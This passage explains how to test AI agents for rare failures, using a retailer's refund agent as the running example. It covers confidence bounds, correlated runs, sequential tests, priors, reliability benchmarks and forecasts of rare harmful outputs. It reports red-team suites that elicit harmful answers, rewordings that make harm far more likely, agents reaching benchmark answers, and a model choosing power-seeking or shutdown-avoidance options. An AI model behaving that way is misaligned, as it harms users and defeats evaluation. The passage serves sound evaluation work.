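The retailer's target for severe errors is 1 in 1 million. To verify this, it would need six years of refunds without a severe error, unless importance sampling or extrapolation can reduce the number of refunds required. These figures also assume that the retailer notices every failure. If its checks catch only 90% of wrong refunds, it needs about 33,300 clean trials instead of 29,956.

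A pass at 95% confidence means that an agent that fails at or above the target rate would pass no more than 5% of the time. It does not mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the target. If developers submit ten versions that all fail once in 10,000 refunds, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

Many published safety tests are too small to rule out rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight test suites for language models, including several made of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts would show no failures 73.1% of the time on StrongREJECT (313 prompts), 59.4% of the time on AdvBench (520 prompts), and 12% of the time on the largest suite (2,100 questions).

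The suites do better with common failures. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. Kaur assumed these harm rates instead of measuring them, so the results describe the suites' sizes and not any particular model. Kaur advises publishing the upper bound on the harm rate. A laboratory that saw no harmful answers to 520 prompts could report that the harm rate on such prompts is probably below 1 in 174, which is more informative than reporting only that it saw none.

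### Records with failures

The exact bound for a record with failures is named after Clopper and Pearson. For *k* failures in *n* trials, it is the failure rate *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, for i from 0 to k

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) use this bound in *CORE-RL* to test control software that a vendor supplies without revealing how it works. They write it as the 95% point of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which any spreadsheet can calculate. The familiar "plus or minus" interval, which assumes a bell curve, is no use here because after trials with no failures it gives a failure rate of zero, plus or minus zero.

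If the agent makes one mistake in 29,956 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.6 in 10,000, so it fails the test even though its observed rate is a third of the target.

### The risk of failing a good agent

A test that allows no failures is hard on good agents. One with half the target failure rate would pass it only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the target rate 74% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, an agent would have to be nearly 60 times better than the target. Testers can reduce this risk by allowing some failures and running more trials:

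| Failures allowed | Trials needed to rule out 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | about 105,000 | 57% | over 99% |
| 10 | about 170,000 | 77% | over 99% |
| 17 | about 255,000 | 90% | over 99% |

If running and checking a test refund costs $1, the last test costs $255,000 to enforce a limit of $10,000 a year in losses. Even the cheapest test costs as much as three years of losses at that limit. Confirming that an agent is good enough is therefore expensive when it is only twice as good as it needs to be, and the retailer may prefer to require a much better agent, which it can test for less.

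Testers have to set the number of allowed failures in advance. Suppose they plan to allow none, see one failure, and decide to continue to 47,400 trials, where one failure is acceptable. An agent that fails once in 10,000 refunds now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

Developers who fix the cause of a failure also have to restart the count, because the repair changes the agent and may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the only way to gain confidence in a repair from testing is to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure.

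They also found that finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In tests of one command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. This is probably because testers find the most frequent faults first, so each later repair removes a rarer one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

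### Running the same cases many times

Writing 30,000 realistic refund cases is a lot of work, so the retailer might write 600 and run each one 50 times. If the 30,000 runs were independent and none failed, they would rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. But runs of the same case tend to succeed or fail together, as METR's data on repeated attempts showed.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

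effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where *m* is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. At a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 30,000 runs carry the information of about 1,900 independent ones. By the rule of three, they rule out only rates above about 1 in 640.

Kaur warns that this correction is approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each case have its own failure rate. Under that model, these failure-free runs are equivalent to about 4,700 independent ones. The resulting upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,560, which is less pessimistic than the correction's but still well above 1 in 10,000.

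The retailer doesn't know the correlation and can't estimate it from a clean record, because runs that all succeed look the same whether or not they are independent. The bound is 1 in 10,000 if the correlation is 0, but only 1 in 200 if it is 1, because every repeat is then redundant. The retailer could roughly estimate the correlation from minor errors, which are more common, but severe errors might cluster differently. It is safer to run many different cases once each, though even these may not be independent if somebody wrote them from a few templates or if they all depend on the same clause of the returns policy.

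Kaur gives an example of how hard clustered results are to interpret. Anthropic sampled five answers from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful response. The share of such prompts is therefore between 0.33% and 3.09%, at 95% confidence. The share of answers that are harmful is more relevant to users, but it is unknown because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

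The same problem arises when an expert tries to talk an agent into misbehaving and adapts each message to the last reply. Kaur counts 100 such messages as a single trial. That one trial can still be very informative. Suppose a campaign of attacks succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A failed campaign then favors the safe model as strongly as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list, none producing a harmful response, favor a harm rate of 1 in 2,000 over 1 in 1,000. To estimate the 90% figure, the testers must first try the attack on a model they know to be unsafe.

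### Stopping early and leaving the verdict open

A sequential test lets testers stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The standard one is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The testers choose a good failure rate *p₀* and a bad one *p₁*, and after each trial they calculate how much more likely the results so far would be at the bad rate:

log of the ratio = failures × ln(p₁ ÷ p₀) + successes × ln((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀))

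Each success lowers the total slightly, and each failure raises it a lot. The agent passes if the total falls to a lower limit and fails if it reaches an upper one. The limits depend on the risks of error the testers accept.

Suppose the retailer wants to distinguish an agent that fails once in 20,000 refunds from one that fails once in 10,000, with a 10% risk of failing the better agent and a 5% risk of passing the worse one. A fixed test needs about 255,000 trials. The sequential test needs about 155,000 on average for the better agent and 103,000 for the worse one. An agent that fails only once in 100,000 refunds would usually pass after about 67,000 trials. Even a perfect agent has to complete about 57,800, compared with 29,956 in the simplest test, because the sequential test also limits the risk of failing an agent that is only twice as good as the target. Each failure adds another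 13,900 trials.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Wald's test to check whether a change has made an agent worse. In one example, the test distinguishes a 90% success rate from 80%. The paper lists an average of 52 runs if the agent is still good and 34 if it has got worse, but the published formula gives about 54 in both cases, which is still about half the number in a fixed test. In the paper's experiments, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100. The agents' success rate stayed at 100% throughout, so the experiments show how quickly a lenient test ends when every run succeeds, but they don't measure how well it detects a worse agent.

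AgentAssay also replaces the usual two verdicts with three. An agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the required level, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive". In Bhardwaj's example, the required success rate is 85% and the agent succeeds 90% of the time. The verdict is inconclusive after 50 and 100 runs, and a pass after 200.

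With 30,000 trials and 95% confidence in each direction, the refund agent would pass with no failures, fail with seven or more, and get an inconclusive result with one to six. An agent with half the target failure rate would get an inconclusive result 78% of the time. This is fairer than failing it, but the retailer would still have to decide whether to use the agent or pay for more trials.

All of these methods assume that the trials are independent and that the agent stays the same during the test. Bhardwaj lists some ways these assumptions can fail. A provider may return stored answers to repeated requests, which makes the agent look more consistent than it is. It may also update the model during the test, which is more likely if the test takes several weeks.

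### Rates too low to test

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a flight-control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

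Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input an hour, and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the average testing time before a failure falls to 32 years. With one input a month, it falls to 16 days. They set such systems aside because real-time software is usually much faster, but many agents are more like these slow systems. The refund agent handles about one case a minute, and the retailer can run many copies at once. If each copy took a minute per case, 1,000 copies would finish 3 million cases in 50 hours.

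Computing time is therefore not the main obstacle for such an agent. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini's look back at their earlier paper, notes that cheap simulation has made much longer tests feasible. Doubts about the test itself then matter more, including whether it judges the results correctly. Suppose the retailer somehow wrote 3 million realistic cases to check its target for severe errors, and the answer key had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong on each case. If every mistake in the key counted as a severe error by the agent, a flawless agent would have only a 5% chance of a clean record.

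They also reject the common reading of their work that testing can never support a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC's safety standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, its strictest level, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

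In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the clean-record formula to the US traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

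Measuring a rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers. At its target rate, the refund agent would take nearly two years to fail 96 times.

### Rates established in use

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledges that it may therefore be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until very many of them are on the road. That is roughly what has happened. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious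 injury or a death, the reduction is 95%.

Waymo's percentages imply that the second figure rests on only about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The exact 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true rate could be nearly three times the observed one and still be far below the human rate. Waymo could show an improvement without billions of miles because a large difference is much easier to establish than a small one. Its comparison has no separate category for deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in that many miles, so even a record of no deaths would barely be enough to show that Waymo's death rate is lower.

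The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent US research group, studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The reduction was 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where there was less data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they report their crashes but not their miles. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that Waymo's rate may not apply elsewhere because its cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance.

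Waymo decides whether new software is safe enough to release by making a safety case, an argument supported by several kinds of evidence. It uses this crash record only afterward, to check the safety case. The record averages over all the software versions that drove those miles.

The retailer can more comfortably establish its rate in live use because each failure costs little. At the target rate, 30,000 live refunds would include about three wrong ones, costing $600 in total, while the same number of tests would cost $30,000. But if the agent were much worse than expected and got 1 refund in 100 wrong, the errors would cost $60,000.

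The retailer can limit this risk by expanding in stages. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 ÷ *n*, so the next *n* refunds should include no more than about three failures on average. The retailer could run 3,000 tests, then 3,000 live refunds, then 6,000, doubling the total each time as long as no failures occur. This works only if the live refunds resemble the ones before them, and it is unsuitable for an agent whose first failure could kill someone.

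### Starting from a prior belief

The calculations so far ignore what developers already know about an agent, such as how they built it and how earlier versions performed. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. Before the test, the tester assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities are called the prior, and the tester updates them with the results. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach because it gives a probability for the event people care about, such as a failure in the coming year.

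A Bayesian analysis by itself saves almost no trials. If the retailer considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, it needs 29,955 clean trials to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, one fewer than the standard calculation requires. After about 30,000 clean refunds, there is an even chance that the next 30,000 will also be clean, and less than a 6% chance of a year without a failure.

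Before the test begins, that prior gives the agent only a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting its target, which is arguably too pessimistic. Suppose instead that the previous version made 10 wrong refunds in 200,000, and the retailer counts those refunds as if the new version had paid them. Before running any tests, the retailer is then 98.9% sure that the new version meets the target, and 3,000 clean tests raise that to 99.1%. Nearly all the confidence comes from assuming that the two versions fail equally often, which the test was supposed to check.

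Bhardwaj also allows earlier results to shorten a sequential test, but the error guarantees hold only if those results come from the same version of the agent or one with a very similar success rate. Littlewood and Strigini use an extreme case to show how much a conclusion can depend on prior belief. An engineer who has tested a system for only 1,000 hours can conclude that it will typically run for a million hours before failing only if they believed nearly that much before the test.

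A developer's track record is only limited evidence that its next product will meet its target. If all *n* earlier products met their targets, and nothing else is known about the developer's chance of success, the probability that the next one will meet its target is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After eight successes out of eight, that probability is 90%. Even this result holds only if the new product is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

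Priors do make it easier to account for how bad each kind of mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. If the regulator starts with even odds between a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in 20,000, it takes 92,097 trials without harm to shift the odds to 100 to 1 in favor of the lower rate. If the regulator already thinks the lower rate is ten times as likely, about 46,000 are enough. A developer who wants to release a model has a reason to argue for the second prior, so someone else should choose which prior to use.

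A strong prior is easiest to defend for simple software. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating good development practice as evidence that a program may have no faults at all, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate. A language model could hardly be faultless, but the short program that blocks refunds larger than the order total might be. Suppose the retailer's engineers have checked that program line by line and are 90% sure that it is perfect. If it isn't, they expect it to miss at least 1 in 10,000 overpayments. Once it has blocked 30,000 attempted overpayments without a miss, the chance that it is faulty falls from 10% to about 0.6% or less. The retailer can therefore be far more confident in its limit on large overpayments if that limit depends on the program rather than the agent.

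## What agent reliability benchmarks can show

Several recent benchmarks test reliability by repeating each task, rewording the instructions or making the tools fail on purpose. They can't replace the retailer's own testing, because they score whole tasks rather than single actions, and the ones described here have between 20 and 165 tasks, far fewer than the 30,000 trials the retailer needs. They are more useful for comparing agents and finding out how an agent tends to fail.

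### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Benchmarks that repeat tasks often report pass@k, the probability that an agent succeeds in at least one of *k* runs of a task, and pass^k, the probability that it succeeds in all of them. τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) cites τ-bench's finding that agents with a 60% success rate in single runs may succeed only 25% of the time when every run has to succeed.

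Suppose two agents each handle the same 100 refund cases five times. Agent A gets the same 90 cases right every time and the other 10 wrong. Agent B has a 90% chance of getting any case right on each attempt.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 90% | 99.999% |
| pass^5 | 90% | 59% |

In live use both agents would get 10% of refunds wrong, because each real case comes up only once. Pass^k shows whether failures are concentrated in particular cases, but it is not a stricter version of the failure rate. Agent A's developers could find its ten bad cases in one round of tests and send similar cases to staff. Agent B could fail on any case. A vote among five runs would cut its failure rate from 10% to under 1%, but would not reduce agent A's.

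If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, testers estimate pass^k as C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), the share of sets of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With four successes in five runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. Cubing the 80% success rate would give 51%, but with so few runs, that method overestimates pass^3 on average.

METR's data on repeated attempts suggested that real agents are more like agent A, and newer results support this. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models three times on each of 100 everyday tasks, in several configurations. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 62.5% of runs. All three runs succeeded 48.8% of the time and all three failed 24.9% of the time. If every task had been equally hard for the model and the runs had been independent, those figures would have been about 24% and 5%. Two-thirds of its failed runs were in sets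 where all three failed.

### Twelve measures of reliability

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues measures much more than repeated success. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 research tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web, reading files and running code, and the 26 airline tasks left in τ-bench after those with errors were removed. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

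They then had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In some runs they added tool faults such as timeouts, and in others they changed data formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and a language model checked the log for rule violations.

| Dimension | Measure | Score (1 is best) |
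|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on, divided by the mean |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 |
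| | Environment | The same ratio with changed formats |
| | Prompts | The same ratio with paraphrases |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a random success has higher stated confidence than a random failure |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation |
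| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the violations |

Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score alone representing predictability.

The fault test injects faults into 20% of tool calls, but the agent sees few of them. In the published outline of the code, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. About one fault in ten survives all three retries, so the agent sees a failure in roughly 2% of its calls. This may be one reason why most models score close to 1 for fault robustness.

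### What the tests found

Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. They were more consistent in the types of action they chose than in the order they took them. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to solve a task. Consistency also depended on the type of work. Princeton University gives GPT-5.5 a consistency score of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other.

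Paraphrased requests caused more trouble than faults did. On GAIA, several models became much less accurate when the same request was reworded. The effect was smaller on τ-bench, where only a few sequences of tool calls are valid and a slight misreading is less likely to lead the agent to take the wrong actions. A refund agent's work is closer to τ-bench, but customers will phrase their complaints in many ways, so the retailer should include paraphrases in its own tests.

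Newer models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. They did not reliably improve at discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successful tasks from failed ones. On τ-bench, most models' confidence barely separated the two. GPT-5.5 scores 0.72 there, where 0.5 is chance, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. A retailer that sent a human reviewer only the refunds in which the agent was least confident would therefore miss many of the wrong ones.

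The newest models broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, the failure that most worries the retailer.

The team has since updated its results in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. In late November 2026 the tracker's newest models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it did not yet cover the GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4 models in ShellBench. The update also corrected the formula for outcome consistency, which had scored every task with mixed results as zero, so four successes out of five counted the same as an even split. It also corrected errors that arose because some agents could reach the GAIA answers, either in a file stored next to the task or on websites that host copies of the benchmark.

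### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues' main conclusion is that two years of rising accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. They designed their reliability measures to be independent of accuracy, and consider reliability a separate concern until accuracy reaches three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%). ShellBench's top score of 62.5% is far below that range.

The measures themselves account for some of the lag, however. Outcome consistency is 1 for a task that an agent always fails or always completes, and 0 for one it completes half the time, so a model that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time gets a lower score. Claude 3 Haiku, which succeeded in 20.5% of its τ-bench runs, has an outcome consistency of 0.761 in Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.5, with 79.5% accuracy, scores 0.829. Haiku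 also gets a perfect score for robustness to paraphrases, partly because an agent that usually fails has little accuracy to lose.

pass^k gives a different picture of the same runs. GPT-5.2's outcome consistency was 0.795, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, so GPT-5.5 improved on it by only 0.034. But the published scores fit three runs per task rather than the five in the paper, and they imply that GPT-5.2 succeeded every time on 12 or 13 of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 18 or 19. A company that needs an agent to succeed repeatedly would consider that a large improvement.

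Predictability has the opposite problem, because it depends heavily on accuracy. If an agent always says it is 100% confident, the Brier score used here equals its accuracy. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy has a correlation of 0.93 with predictability and 0.92 with overall reliability, but only 0.54 with consistency. The overall score therefore rises with accuracy, but over a narrow range. The least accurate agent completes 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.69, while the top score is 0.87.

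An outside reviewer of an earlier version on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, asked whether the twelve measures were correlated. The reviewer strongly recommended the paper but questioned weighting the measures equally, since a bank would care far more about harm than about varying costs. Other criticisms were that models are poor judges of their own confidence and that nobody had established how well the language-model judge assesses harm.

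Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures and weights is subjective, that the judge may be unreliable, and that they used only one scaffold per benchmark. ShellBench suggests that the scaffold can matter a lot. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all three runs 54.7% of the time in the Codex scaffold and 37.7% in Claude Code.

Their claim is therefore stronger as a warning against relying on average accuracy than as a statement about progress. Accuracy alone would not have shown that many agents are sensitive to wording or that their confidence poorly predicts which tasks they got wrong. Both matter to a retailer deciding what its staff should review.

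### Safety failures in everyday tasks

ShellBench is larger and more recent. Its developers grouped more than 10 million requests to personal assistants and built 100 tasks from them, such as choosing a restaurant, replying to a clinic or checking freight charges. Each task comes with a cluttered workspace that typically holds 188 files, some out of date. In November 2026, Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. They left out one combination of model and scaffold, so the total was 53,100 runs.

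On average, agents succeeded in 44.4% of runs, with a pass@3 of 61.2% and a pass^3 of 28.2%. In 15.7% of runs, the agent failed at least one safety criterion, for example by revealing private information or recommending a duplicate payment. This safety failure rate ranged from 9.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 24.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Among runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% still failed on safety.

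An agent can fail a safety criterion here by leaving something out, without doing anything dangerous. Among the tasks chosen for public release, the most frequently failed safety criterion required a plan to cover a child's school pickup, and an answer that didn't mention the pickup failed it. The researchers judged that an omission was enough to fail six of the ten most-failed criteria in that group.

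The pass rate depends just as much on how failure is defined. In the restaurant task, agents chose the right venue in 522 of 531 runs but passed only 152, mostly because they didn't name all the files behind their decision, as the task required. Removing the criteria on naming sources and avoiding outdated information lowers GPT-6 Astra's failure rate on the whole benchmark from 37.5% to 25.3% on the same runs.

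The grader was GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the 12 models tested and finished third. People who judged a sample of the same criteria without seeing its verdicts agreed with 89.9% of them. However, they confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures it had reported in the sample, and they found failures in 3 of the 84 safety criteria it had passed. About 94% of all its safety verdicts were passes, so if the sample is representative, it missed nearly as many real failures as it caught. The total failure count could still be roughly right, because the false alarms and missed failures partly cancel out. But a developer who read only the flagged runs would spend much of the time on false alarms and miss about half of the real failures.

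### How small a difference a benchmark can detect

Gupta's ReliabilityBench illustrates the problem of small samples. It has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gupta tested two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each with two agent designs. The simpler design, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting, while Reflexion also has the agent reflect on its failures. Each combination of model and design ran twice on every task, at three levels of rewording, with and without tool faults. A further experiment on types of fault brought the total to 1,280 runs.

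Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the heaviest rewording. That is 14 more failures in 160 runs, enough to take seriously even though they came from only 20 tasks. Two other conclusions rest on differences that chance could easily produce. Gupta reports that the simpler design is more robust, but under the heaviest rewording it succeeded in 72 of 80 runs, compared with 69 of 80 for Reflexion. The finding that rate limits are the most damaging fault is based on a difference of two runs out of 80.

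ShellBench shows that repeating runs on the same tasks can add little precision. Each model completed about 4,500 runs. Gemini 4 Carbon failed on safety 11.1 percentage points more often than GPT-6 Astra, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 16.1 points. If the runs had been independent, the interval would have extended only about 1.5 points either way. The actual interval is more than three times as wide because the benchmark has only 100 tasks, and a different set of tasks could have given a different result. The top three models' pass rates differ by 1.1 points, which is too little to show which is best.

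These limits matter even more for rare failures. The table gives the upper confidence bound, at 95% confidence, if an agent had a clean record on each benchmark:

| Tests of one model | Bound if all runs are independent | Bound if repeats add no information |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, 26 tasks, 3 runs each | 3.8% | 10.9% |
| τ-bench, 26 tasks, 5 runs each | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| GAIA, 165 tasks, 5 runs each | 0.36% | 1.8% |
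| ReliabilityBench, 20 tasks, 480 runs | 0.62% | 13.9% |
| ShellBench, 100 tasks, 4,500 runs | 0.07% | 3.0% |

Even the best figure in the table is nearly seven times the retailer's target of 0.01%, and it holds only if runs are independent. GPT-6 Astra's results on ShellBench imply a correlation of about 0.63 between repeated runs of the same task. With that correlation, 130 runs without a failure on the 26 τ-bench tasks would still be consistent with failure rates of up to about 8%.

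No agent has a clean record on these benchmarks. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in five of its 78 τ-bench runs (6.4%) and GPT-5.2 in four of 78 (5.1%), a difference of one run. Even if the runs were independent, GPT-5.5's true rate could be from 2% to 14%.

Benchmark developers also have little reason to build the test the retailer needs. They want tasks that some agents fail, because a task that every agent completes can't help rank them. The retailer needs a huge number of different tasks that a good agent will almost always complete. It can still borrow the benchmarks' methods. If it ran 300 of its own cases three times each, in both the original wording and a paraphrase, it could find out which kinds of refund its agent always gets wrong and which it gets right only with some wordings.

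## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Plain testing would take about 3 million test cases without a severe error to verify the retailer's target of one such error per million refunds. A refund paid to a stranger is one example of a severe error. Researchers have tried two methods that need fewer runs. Extrapolation measures how likely the agent is to fail on each test case and projects from the riskiest ones. Importance sampling deliberately makes failures more common and corrects the estimate for the change. Both have worked in experiments, but on much simpler tasks than a refund case with 20 tool calls.

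### Unlucky runs and unlucky cases

If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of paying a stranger in every case it handles, testers can find the failure by running any case often enough. If it always pays a stranger in one case out of a million and never in the others, repeating an ordinary case will never reveal the failure. Most agents are somewhere in between, and the rate is an average over cases:

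failure rate = Σ (how often the case comes up × probability that the agent fails on it)

So an estimate needs both the probability of failure on a fixed case and the way that probability varies from case to case.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that testing one answer per question can miss many rare failures. They put the 313 harmful questions in StrongREJECT to five small open models. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When it answered each question 10,000 times at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A language model judged the answers, and a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would by itself flag 63% of the questions. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge's rate is lower, but some of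 the rare failures may still be false alarms.

A question's wording matters at least as much. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each question 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most dangerous rewording.

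### Extrapolating from the riskiest test cases

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures from tests in which none occurred. Their method relies on the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a given query makes the model produce the unwanted behaviour. A query that has never caused a failure still has one, and it may be higher for some queries than for others. The forecast takes five steps:

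1. Draw *m* test queries from the same distribution as the queries the model will get in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
3. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the tiny probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries that score higher) = aψ + b.
5. To forecast the riskiest of *n* queries, set the share to 1 ÷ n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b) ÷ a, and convert the score back to a probability.

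The straight line in step 4 comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line straight.

Suppose the retailer tests 1,000 refund cases. The riskiest has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a severe error, the tenth riskiest has a 1 in a million chance, and the eight between them fall on the line. The forecast is then:

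| Number of cases | Forecast chance of a severe error on the riskiest case |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 500,000 (a year) | 1 in 1,100 |

The riskiest case of the year would probably still go well, but the retailer has to add up the probabilities of severe errors across all its cases to estimate how many to expect. On this line, the riskiest 1% of cases would cause about 0.03 severe errors a year, well within the limit of 0.5. The retailer could then add the expected errors from the other 99%, using the probabilities it measured.

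Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, which suggests some forecasts were very inaccurate. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

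In another test, closer to what an agent does, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points when no test prompt had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

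Step 2 is hard because measuring a probability of 1 in a million by repetition takes many millions of runs for a single query. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by computing the exact probability of one harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. But a model can word the same harmful instructions in many ways. When they sampled whole answers instead, they usually drew 100 per query, which is enough to measure probabilities of a few per cent. The forecasts still worked reasonably well in that range.

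### When the riskiest cases are missing from the test

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Even if they do, a small sample can miss a rare kind of query. Suppose 1 refund in 100,000 involves two customers with the same name and address, and the agent always pays the wrong one. A test of 1,000 refunds would have a 99% chance of including none of these. The line would then describe only the other refunds, and the forecast would be reassuring even though the agent would pay the wrong customer five times a year.

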